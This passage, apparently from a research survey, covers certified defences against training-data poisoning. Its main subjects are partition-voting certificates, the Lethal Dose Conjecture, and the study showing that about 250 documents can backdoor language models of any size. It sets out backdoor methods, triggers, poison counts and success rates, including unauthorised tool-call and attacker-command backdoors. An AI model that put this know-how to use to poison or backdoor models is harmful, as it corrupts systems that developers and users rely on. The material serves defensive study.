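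| Model | Edits | Stable, ordinary vote | Stable, run-off vote | Valid, TPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

Ghitu and Wicker's comparison includes the run-off method of Rezaei and colleagues, which helps much more with generated text than it did with images, probably because several tokens can begin an acceptable answer and split the first round of voting. At nine edits, more prompts have guaranteed stability under the run-off than guaranteed validity under TPA. An output that can't change can't become the harmful target, so the run-off may be the better defence against targeted attacks of that size.

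The guarantees for longer passages are modest. With one edit, the stable part of an answer averages about six tokens under the ordinary vote and eight under the run-off. With nine edits, it averages between 0.25 and 1.3 tokens. TPA can rule out the harmful answer for longer, averaging 20 to 25 tokens with one edit and 8 to 9 with nine.

The models chose their tokens with some randomness, so the developer must hold those random draws fixed as well as the training. There is also no measure of how good the ensembles' answers were.

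The experiments computed collective certificates for batches of 100 separate prompts instead of actual conversations. These certificates improved stability by up to about nine percentage points. The reported gains for validity are much larger and hard to believe. For OLMo-1B at nine edits, the share of prompts safe from a harmful first token rises from 54.8% to 99%.

This conflicts with the results for individual prompts. On 17.4% of the prompts, seven edits are enough to force the harmful token, which means no other token has more than 14 of the 20 votes. If the attacker takes over nine models at random, there is at least a 78% chance on each of these prompts that every other token is left with eight votes or fewer, so the harmful token wins. Some choice of nine models must therefore succeed on about 14% of all prompts at once, so the collective guarantee can't exceed about 86% on the same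 prompts. The published program also has a condition reversed, so the attacker can use only models that already vote for the harmful token. If the code has the same error, it would find hardly any successful attacks.

### What the text certificates cover

The certificates cover only poisoning of the fine-tuning or preference data. All the voting models share the same base model, so the developer has to trust that model and its training data, as with pretrained image features. Ghitu and Wicker list instruction following among the tasks they certify, but report no separate experiment on it.

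The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. However, it compares 500 models choosing among 150 tools with 20 models writing free text, so the difference may have little to do with the training method.

Another experiment tested an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far beyond any certified radius, to make the model mention a chosen subject whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?". With OLMo-1B and Tesla as the subject, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. It succeeded less often against the ensemble in every setting. Voting probably explains part of the difference, but each model in the ensemble also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it had less time to learn the backdoor.

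### Numerical predictions

Small changes to a numerical prediction are usually harmless. If poisoning moves an estimated house price from $310,000 to $311,000, a buyer will hardly care. A useful certificate therefore guarantees that the prediction stays within a chosen range. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd show how to obtain such a certificate from a vote.

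As in DPA, the ensemble has an odd number of models, T, trained on disjoint partitions of the training data. It predicts the median of their outputs. One poisoned model could move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within a given range until enough of the outputs have moved outside it.

To certify that the median stays at or below a limit ξ, we can treat each model's prediction as a vote for "within the limit" or "above the limit". The median is within the limit exactly when most of the models are. If N models are within it, the certified radius is

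R = N − ⌈T/2⌉.

Suppose seven models value a house at 290, 300, 305, 310, 320, 335 and 360 thousand dollars. The median is 310. Six predictions are at or below an upper limit of 350, and four are enough to keep the median there, so the radius for that limit is 6 − 4 = 2. Three edits could push three of those six predictions above 350, and the median with them. All seven predictions are above a lower limit of 270, so the radius for that limit is 7 − 4 = 3. The radius for the range from 270 to 350 is 2, the smaller of the two.

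In their experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd centred the range on the true value, so a certified prediction is also accurate to within the tolerance.

| Task | Training examples | Tolerance | Accuracy of one model on all the data | Models | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (Ames) | 2,600 | 15% | 90.4% | 25 | 57.4% at 8 edits |
| House prices (Ames) | 2,600 | 15% | 90.4% | 251 | 51.8% at 20 edits |
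| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 15% | 73.6% | 501 | 50.7% at 150 edits |
| Temperature | 308,000 | 3 °C | 85.9% | 3,001 | 67.7% at 600 edits |

A wider tolerance generally raises certified accuracy, so the radii are hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance. The 251 house-price models lose a lot of accuracy in return for the guarantee, and even at a radius of 1 their certified accuracy is only 63.1%. The simple linear models for diamonds and temperature lose little accuracy when the data is split.

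The same reduction works for other voting methods. In a nearest-neighbour version, the prediction is the median value of the training examples most similar to the input, and each edit can replace at most one of them. With about half the training set as neighbours, this method had a certified accuracy of 40.1% on the Ames houses at 80 edits, compared with 0.2% for the 251 models. But its accuracy without poisoning was only 54.3%.

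Hammoudeh and Lowd also certify larger radii by showing that some models need more than one edit before their predictions leave the range. They retrain each model repeatedly, leaving out a different example from its partition each time. If the prediction always stays within the range, an attacker must delete at least two examples to move it outside. With 51 models predicting temperature, the ordinary radius can't exceed 25, but this method certified 76.8% of predictions against 50 deletions. It doesn't cover insertions, because nobody can retrain on every example that an attacker might add.

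## The limit set by how much data a learner needs

In DPA an edit can change only one vote, so it might seem that a developer could certify any number of edits by training enough models. But with more models, each one learns from fewer examples. Suppose a developer splits N training examples into parts of m examples, and let Δ(m) be the vote margin, as a share of all votes, that models trained on m examples produce for some input. Ignoring ties and rounding, the certified radius is

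r ≈ (N/m) · Δ(m)/2.

Halving m doubles the number of models, but the radius grows only if the margin stays above half its previous value. On CIFAR-10 the margin shrank too much, so Levine and Feizi's median radius fell when they increased the number of models from 50 to 250.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, then no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N.

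The formal version concerns a single test input x₀, whose most probable label is y₀. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner predicts y₀ with probability at least τ, a fixed constant such as 0.9. The conjecture is that, for every learner and every training set size N, an attacker who knows the clean data distribution can lower the probability of y₀ to that of a random guess, using on average at most a constant times N/n insertions and deletions.

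The conjecture excludes learners that have the answer built in, since they need no examples and poisoned data can't affect them. It also sets a separate limit for each input. Handwritten 1s are usually easier to learn than 8s, so they should tolerate more poisoned examples.

Intuitively, if one training example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. For a training set of N = 50,000 examples and n = 1,000, this takes 50 poisoned examples. A learner that needs 1,000 clean examples will then have trouble finding them.

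### The argument from total variation distance

Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with a more general argument. Let U and V be two possible distributions of the training data that call for different predictions on x₀. To predict correctly, the learner has to tell which distribution the data came from. The total variation distance δ between U and V is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. By the coupling lemma, examples can be drawn in pairs, one from U and one from V, so that the two differ with probability δ.

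Suppose we draw n such pairs. The chance that at least one pair contains two different examples is at most nδ, and if none does, the learner gets the same data in both cases. The probability of any given prediction can therefore differ by at most nδ between U and V, so the learner needs at least τ/δ examples for a difference of τ.

The attacker can use the same pairs to replace each of N clean examples from U with its partner from V. Only about δN examples change, but the resulting training set has exactly the same distribution as clean data from V. A learner that would be right about V is now wrong about U. With δ = 0.01, a learner needs at least 80 clean examples to achieve a difference of 0.8, and an attacker has to replace about 100 examples in a training set of 10,000.

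### A proved case

Wang and colleagues describe a task called Bijection Uncovering, in which each of k inputs has its own one of k labels, and the learner doesn't know which label belongs to which input. The task resembles classification with perfect features, where the images fall into k clean clusters and only the label of each cluster is unknown. If someone swaps two labels throughout the training data, the learner's probabilities for those two labels must swap too.

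Take any other label y₁. With probability (1 − 2/k)ⁿ, neither y₀ nor y₁ appears among n random examples. Swapping the two labels then changes nothing, so the learner must give them equal probability and is right at most half the time. Its accuracy on x₀ is therefore at most

1 − ½ · (1 − 2/k)ⁿ.

When k = 100, reaching 90% accuracy requires at least 80 examples. A learner that memorises its data reaches it with 230, because a sample of that size probably includes x₀. The number of examples needed, n, is therefore proportional to k.

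To attack a learner that does better than chance, the attacker picks a label y₁ that the learner predicts for x₀ with probability at most 1/k, and swaps y₀ and y₁ throughout the training set. The learner then predicts y₀ for x₀ with the probability it previously gave y₁. On average the attacker relabels 2N/k examples, or 200 out of 10,000 when k = 100. Wang and colleagues count each relabelled example as one edit; it would count as two under the symmetric difference, which changes only the constant.

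"Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning" gives proofs for two other tasks. In Instance Memorization, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the attacker only has to delete the copies of x₀. In Isotropic Gaussian Classification, each class is a round cloud of points around an unknown centre.

### Where the conjecture fails

Nobody seems to have published a general proof of the conjecture or a counterexample to it. But with noisy data, the conjecture can't hold as stated with the same constant for all tasks. The total variation argument shows only that n is at least about 1/δ, and noise can make n much larger.

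Suppose the training data consists of tosses of a coin that lands on one side 51% of the time, and the learner has to predict the more likely side. Being right with 90% probability takes about n = 4,100 tosses, so N/n is about 240 for a training set of N = 1,000,000 tosses. In a training set that size, the more likely side leads by about 20,000 tosses. If the learner predicts the majority side, an attacker needs nearly 10,000 edits on average to make it wrong half the time. For a coin that lands on one side 50.1% of the time and a training set of a hundred million tosses, N/n is still about 240, but the attacker needs nearly 100,000 edits. The number of edits is about 40 times N/n for the first coin and about 400 times N/n for the second, so no constant factor relates the two quantities.

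The Gaussian proof has the same gap. It shows that a learner needs at least about k/Δ examples for k classes, where Δ is a total variation distance that shrinks as the two nearest centres become equally far from x₀. It also shows that poisoning a share Δ/k of the data breaks any defence. When Δ is small, however, the learner needs at least about k/Δ² examples, so the attack is valid but larger than N/n, and n doesn't predict its size.

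### Results from learning theory

A similar rule holds for the average error when the data has no noise. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) considered an attacker who knows the test input and can replace b of the N training examples. They used a vote inspired by DPA to prove that certified learning is possible whenever b grows more slowly than N.

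A simpler result of theirs shows why, though it has no certificate and assumes that the attacker can't predict the random draw. If b of the N training examples are poisoned, the learner trains on a random subsample of √(N/b) examples, which contains poison with probability at most √(b/N). With 1,000 poisoned examples in a million, the learner can use 32 examples at a 3% risk, and with a million poisoned examples in a trillion, it can use 1,000 at a 0.1% risk. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, more data no longer helps in this way, and Gao and colleagues proved that robust learning is then impossible in general.

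*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with two classes and no noise, the lowest error a learner can guarantee when a share η of its training data is poisoned is proportional to dη. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Without poisoning, the worst-case error after n examples is about d/n. A learner that needs n clean examples to reach a given error can therefore keep the error near that level with a poisoned share of about 1/n, or N/n of N training examples, as in the conjecture.

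The learner of Hanneke and colleagues is similar to DPA. It splits the data into 7ηN parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. With N = 100,000 and η = 0.1%, there are 700 models with about 143 examples each, and the attacker can affect at most 100 of them. The attacker needs 350 wrong models to win the vote, so at least 250 must be wrong before the attack. If the models' average error rate is p, this happens on at most a fraction 2.8p of inputs. The models' error rate is proportional to dη, so the error under attack is too. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, although the constants in their upper and lower bounds are far apart.

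In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) found that with noisy labels, the unavoidable extra error is about √(dη), compared with √(d/n) for clean data. A poisoned share of η = 1/n therefore again adds about as much error as having only n examples. This is consistent with the coin example because the learner there only has to handle a 51% coin, while a single learner here must handle every coin, including some so nearly fair that a little poison can flip the majority.

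Reaching this rate requires a randomised learner. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that, for any deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an attacker can force about twice as many errors as the best classifier in the family makes. Chornomaz and colleagues use a method familiar from differential privacy to choose a classifier at random, favouring those with low training error. If the learner is suitably designed, an attacker gains nothing by seeing the random choices in advance.

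### Better learners give larger certificates

If each DPA model gets the n examples it needs and the vote margin is 0.8, the certified radius is about 0.4 · N/n. Where the conjecture holds, no defence can beat this by more than a constant factor, including learner-aware certificates that need few partitions, though a constant factor can still matter a lot in practice. Even in the coin example, the simple majority is like a version of DPA in which every model learns from one toss, so it would be a mistake to insist that each model be accurate.

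A learner that needs half as much data should allow twice as many partitions, and so about twice the radius. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made rules for distorting training images so that a network learns more from each one. Models trained this way needed only half as many images on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as many on traffic signs, to be about as accurate as the earlier models. Wang and colleagues then increased the number of partitions until the models were only as accurate as before. At similar certified accuracy, the number of edits that DPA tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

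Augmentation may not account for all of the improvement. The new models also used a lower learning rate, smaller batches, and three to five times as many training epochs. One of the two sets of augmentation rules for CIFAR-10 was designed for that data set, and rules tuned on untrusted data would invalidate the certificate. The other set, designed for ImageNet, avoids this problem and gave a similar improvement.

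### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour classification seemed to beat DPA by a wide margin as a defence. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples most similar to the input and predicts their most common label. Jia, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that this is already a vote in which each neighbour counts once.

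Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 nearest neighbours of an image are labelled "7" and 1,000 are labelled "1". Inserting, deleting or altering one training example can replace at most one neighbour, which narrows the gap by at most two votes. After 999 such changes, "7" is still ahead. In DPA, by contrast, an altered image can affect two voters.

A variant counts every training example within a fixed distance of the input. On MNIST, with 1,000 poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 40.8 percentage points higher than DPA's and 22.9 points higher than bagging's. DPA's certified accuracy was necessarily zero, because its 2,500 models can't certify predictions against more than 625 altered images. Jia and colleagues also certified groups of test images together, which accounted for 15.1 points of the variant's certified accuracy. Grouping helps because deleting a training image labelled "7" takes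 a vote away from the right answer only for test images of a 7, so the attacker has to divide the deletions among the classes.

The nearest-neighbour methods compare images by the directions of their edges, using a fixed formula that the attacker can't influence. The formula supplies prior knowledge that DPA's networks had to learn from their small shares of the data. Wang and colleagues gave DPA base classifiers that used the same features and the same kind of neighbour vote. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 then became similar to that of the nearest-neighbour methods, which shows that their advantage had come from the learner, as the conjecture would suggest.

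### ImageNet

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a much larger data set, 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. To save computation, they divided the width of each network by √k, where k is the number of models. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so k narrow networks should need about as much as one full-width network. The attack columns show how often the model assigned test images with a trigger to the attacker's class.

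| Models | Training time (hours) | Time to classify 50,000 images (seconds) | Accuracy | Right class among top 100 | Attack success, 16 × 16 patch, 32 poisoned images | Attack success, one pixel, 1,281 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 13.6 | 52.53% | 97.03% | 70.27% | 67.36% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 26.6 | 35.92% | 92.70% | 54.20% | 15.45% |
| 7 | 3.0 | 44.7 | 25.96% | 88.72% | 47.36% | 1.91% |
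| 16 | 2.9 | 77.9 | 18.29% | 83.17% | 22.51% | 0.35% |

Training became faster, but accuracy fell by almost a third with only three models. Lack of data explains most of the loss. A single network half as wide as the original reached 50.72% accuracy when trained on all the images, while a vote among four such networks, each trained on a quarter of the images, reached 32.06%. With 16 models, the radius can't exceed eight edits, or 0.0006% of the training set. There is no median radius because accuracy is below 50%.

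A bigger data set doesn't guarantee a bigger radius if the task also needs more data. ImageNet has 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 times as many classes. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest workable number of models by dividing the size of the data set by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. The developer can find out how many examples a model needs by training a few models on small samples.

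DPA resisted actual attacks better than its certificates guarantee. The one-pixel backdoor worked on 67.36% of the images when a single model trained on 1,281 poisoned examples, but it almost never worked against 16 models that each received about 80 of them. The share of poisoned data was the same in both cases, so the 16 models must have had too few poisoned examples to learn the trigger. A backdoor, like any other pattern, takes a certain amount of data to learn, and the larger patch took much less than the single pixel. With 384 poisoned images, the patch succeeded 97.25% of the time against 16 models, almost as often as against one.

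### Pretrained features and the trust they require

Features from a pretrained network can reduce n far more than augmentation does. Jia and colleagues tried CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, with their nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at 500 poisoned examples rose by 43 percentage points. The shared features that Levine and Feizi used against label flips also reduce n. *FCert* (2024) certifies classifiers that use such a pretrained model to learn from a handful of examples per class, and includes a proof that an attack with one more poisoned example than the certified radius can succeed.

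All of these certificates assume that the features are clean. Jia and colleagues left pretrained features out of their main experiments because an attacker might have poisoned them. A developer who uses CLIP to classify 50,000 photographs gets a certificate that covers those photographs, but has to trust the 400 million image-text pairs that CLIP was trained on. In the extreme case, a pretrained model that can already do the task needs no further examples, so its radius is unlimited, but the certificate covers none of the data the model learned from.

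Trusting pretraining data from the open web is hard to justify, especially since Davies and Gal (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that as few as 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in a language model.

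## Why backdoor attacks usually exceed the certified radius

DPA's median certified radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 is 0.018% of the training set. A backdoor attack that poisons 1% of the same data uses 500 images, which is about 56 times the radius if the attacker inserts them. If the attacker alters existing images instead, each counts as two edits, so the attack is about 111 times the radius.

Many backdoors need to poison much less than 1% of the training data. In the PECAN experiments, 20 patched images out of 10,000 were enough on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, Wang and Feizi reached a success rate of 85.22% with 64 patched images and 95.04% with 128, or 0.01% of the data. Even these attacks far exceed the certificates, because the largest ensemble Wang and Feizi tested had 16 models and could certify at most eight edits. A one-pixel trigger needed more poisoned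 images, working on only 0.52% of test images with 384 but on 67.36% with 1,281.

Targeted attacks on clean inputs can be small too. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), give 0.1% of the data as an example of how little poison a defence may tolerate, and cite attacks with and without triggers. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 images. In web-scale collections, even a tiny share is a large number of images. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

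On easy tasks, the certified radius does exceed the size of some attacks. Poisoning 0.2% of MNIST means altering 120 images, which is 240 edits because each alteration counts as a removal and an insertion. DPA's best median radius on MNIST is 509.

### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which few attackers could plant. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

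In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient use of a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The data sets therefore ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each data set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they trained three models for each combination of model size, data set size and number of poisoned documents.

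The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder for a language model to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the attack worked about equally well whether they made up 0.0035% of the standard data set, as for the smallest model, or 0.00016%, as for the largest.

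In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the new examples with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing these examples densely into a few batches made each one less effective, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

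Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed, which rose by only three or four according to a formula they fitted to these results. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed does depend on training settings. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised it from 20 to 90.

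Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switch backdoor in Pythia, and fine-tuning on examples that taught the model to answer in English almost eliminated it. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours.

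### Follow-ups in 2026

More complicated behaviours seem to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times to make an unauthorised tool call alongside the one the user wanted. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples predicted success, but their share of the data did not. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a much weaker test of whether number matters more than share than the earlier fine-tuning experiments, which covered a hundredfold range.

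Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pretraining data and then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor had to survive this later training and make the model run a command chosen by the attacker. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. When they poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens (about 500,000 poisoned documents), the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary file path, but on only 10.5% if it was a rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, a single run gave 1.4%, so 250 documents are probably too few for a backdoor of this kind.

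| Study | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, 13B model, pretraining | 250 | 0.00016% | Backdoor works in all runs |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German, fine-tuning | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | Success above 80% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Extra tool call, fine-tuning | About 1,000 | 24–56% | Success often above 90% |
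| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, rare trigger, pretraining | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, ordinary trigger, pretraining | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts |

The number of poisoned examples also seems to matter more than their share when there is no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They fixed the poisoned share, but larger models trained on more text, so we can compare models that received similar amounts of poison at different shares. About 260,000 poisoned tokens raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 9.5 percentage points. About 284,000 raised a 709-million-parameter model's preference by 11.1 points, although the poisoned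 share of its training text was only a tenth of the smaller model's. With ten times as much poison in each, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Later instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation based on an exact analysis of a single artificial neuron. If the neuron's features are fixed, an attacker who reduces the poisoned share of the data by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times stronger. If the neuron adapts its features to the data, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about three times stronger. Under this theory, a fixed number of poisoned examples still becomes less effective as the clean data grows, but slowly.

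Unlike backdoors, attacks on a model's general quality would be diluted by more clean data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) modelled the loss of quality on clean text as a function of the poisoned share of the data, and a power law in that share fitted their pretraining runs well.

### What certifying against 250 documents would take

Under DPA, 250 inserted documents can change 250 votes, so the winner needs a lead of 500 for the prediction to be certified. That requires at least 500 models, and with exactly 500, all of them must agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the undivided data would support one with 13 billion.

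Unanimity is unlikely, and a narrower margin requires more models:

| Vote for the top two answers | Models needed | Tokens per model | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 500 | 520 million | 26 million |
| 90% and 10% | 625 | 416 million | 21 million |
| 75% and 25% | 1,000 | 260 million | 13 million |
| 60% and 30% | 1,667 | 156 million | 8 million |

Twenty tokens per parameter is a guideline for efficient training, so a developer could train somewhat larger models by repeating the same text. But each model would still learn from at most one five-hundredth of the corpus. The ensemble would also need this margin on the prompt that contains the trigger, and on every token of the answer that the certificate covers.

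Fine-tuning is more promising, because all the models can start from the same pretrained model if the developer trusts it. Ghitu and Wicker obtained a median certified radius of 249 edits for tool calling. This is well above the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that made GPT-3.5-Turbo switch languages, but below the 750 or more that the tool-call backdoor needed. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the attack sizes and certified radii here are of similar magnitude.

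### Whether larger data sets favour the defender

If an attack needs a constant number of examples, more clean data should eventually help the defender. Suppose the attack takes A inserted examples, and each base classifier needs m examples to give a vote margin of Δ. By the formula for the radius in the previous section, DPA can certify against the attack once the training set has at least

N = 2Am/Δ

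examples. On CIFAR-10, the median radius of 9 corresponds to a margin of about 0.36 with 1,000 images per model. Certifying against 500 inserted images at that margin would take about 2.8 million images and 2,800 models. The data set would have to be 56 times larger, but the attacker would still have only 500 images.

The evidence supports the assumption about attacks reasonably well for simple backdoors, but the assumption that m stays fixed is harder to defend. Developers of language models usually train larger models when they have more text, as Souly and colleagues did. If each base model grows in proportion to the data set, the number of partitions stays the same and so does the largest possible radius. A larger data set therefore favours the defender only if the developer gives up some of the improvement in quality that the extra data could have provided.

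The computation an ensemble needs depends on how good its models have to be. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training 500 models with 26 million parameters, each on 1/500 of the tokens, would take about 1/500 of the computation of training one 13-billion-parameter model. Running all 500 would take about as much computation as running the large model, although small networks tend to use hardware less efficiently. However, the small models would be much less capable than the large one.

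Training 500 models with 13 billion parameters each would require 130 trillion tokens and 500 times the computation of training one such model. Running them would also take 500 times the computation. With 600 million parameters each, the models would need only 6 trillion tokens, and training them all would take about 1.07 times the computation of training the single 13-billion-parameter model, but running them would still take 23 times as much. The developer therefore has to trade off data, computation and model quality against one another.

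More data may also help the attacker because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a larger corpus offers more places to insert malicious text. If attackers can poison a fixed share of the data, the number of examples they can poison grows as fast as the certified radius. More data therefore favors the defender only when the attacker's access grows more slowly than the dataset.

### Counting sources instead of examples

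A single attacker can often add thousands of examples as easily as ten, but controlling many independent sources may be harder. Suppose a developer assigns web pages to partitions by hashing the name of the website instead of the content of each page, so that all the pages from one site go to the same model. DPA's proof still works if we count websites instead of edits, because an attacker who controls r websites can change at most r votes, however many pages those sites contain. If 31 of 50 models vote for the winner and 12 for the runner-up, the guarantee holds against an attacker who controls up to nine websites.

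Keeping each source's data in one partition helps most when a single source contains a lot of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training corpus. That attack is huge compared with one that uses 250 documents, but it would change only one vote if all of Wikipedia were in one partition. Similarly, attackers who buy expired domains and replace the images they once hosted would be limited by the number of domains they buy, however many images each one supplies.

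An attacker may be able to poison a training corpus by posting comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimated how often an automated comment would end up in a corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 web pages they scanned. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed developers' training-data filters. Multiplying these three rates implies that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would need to attempt comments on roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents in the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools, although they did not test it on real websites.

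The resulting documents could come from as many as 250 sites, in which case a certificate by website would be no better than one by document. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text of a page. A developer who could do this reliably could put all comments in one partition, so the whole campaign would change only one vote.

Partitioning by contributor has a similar weakness, because one person may be able to register many accounts. It suits a known group of paid annotators better than anonymous users. In either case, each model learns from a narrower range of material than it would from a random sample. The models may therefore disagree more often, which reduces the vote margin.

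### Temporal aggregation

Partitioning by date relies on the fact that attackers cannot go back in time. Wang and Feizi use it to certify predictions against attacks of any size, as long as the attacks are limited in time. They define two measures:

- earliness: the time from the start of the attack to the end of data collection;
- duration: the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

If data collection ends in December and an attacker inserts examples from March to May, the attack's earliness is ten months and its duration is three, counting the first and last months. Both figures are the same whether the attacker inserts a hundred examples or a million.

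The guarantee requires dates that the attacker cannot falsify. A date printed on a web page is unsuitable if the site's owner can change it, but the developer can use the date its own crawler first found the page. The guarantee still holds if the attacker delays an example by blocking it and inserting it again later, as long as both dates fall within the attack period.

Temporal aggregation trains one new model in each period, for example each month, on the data from the latest n months. The most recent k models then vote. An attack that began τ months before the end of data collection can affect only the newest τ models. Let a be the number of votes for the winner among the older models, and b the number for a rival. The prediction is safe if

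a ≥ b + τ,

with one more vote required if the rival would win a tie. Suppose there are 24 models and the attack began eight months ago. If the 16 older models voted 13 to 3, the rival can reach at most 11 votes, so the prediction stays the same even if the attacker replaced all the data from the last eight months.

Each month's data helps train n consecutive models, so an attack lasting τ months can affect τ + n − 1 consecutive models. The attack may have ended long ago, so the certificate checks every possible position. When 24 models all agree and their prediction wins ties, the method can certify robustness to an attack lasting 12 months if each model trains on one month of data, but only one month if each trains on twelve.

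Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories. They tested the method on the last 35 months, always training only on earlier months. The models were simple classifiers on top of a pretrained language model, which the developer has to trust.

With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the method certified a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The data set has about 2,700 headlines per month, so even a six-month attack could replace more than 16,000 of them. Accuracy was only slightly lower than the 54.09% of a single model trained on the latest month.

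The loss of accuracy was small partly because news changes quickly. Training one model on twelve months of data instead of one slightly lowered its average accuracy, to 53.15%. Accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%. Partitioning by month therefore gave up little useful data overall, but this may not hold for tasks where old examples remain valuable.

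The method could also leave each language model more data than a certificate against 250 documents does. If 260 billion tokens were spread evenly over 24 months, each monthly model would receive about 10.8 billion, enough for 540 million parameters. An attacker who posted all 250 documents in one month would change only one vote. But an attacker who posted about ten documents a month for two years could reach every model, and the certificate would no longer apply.

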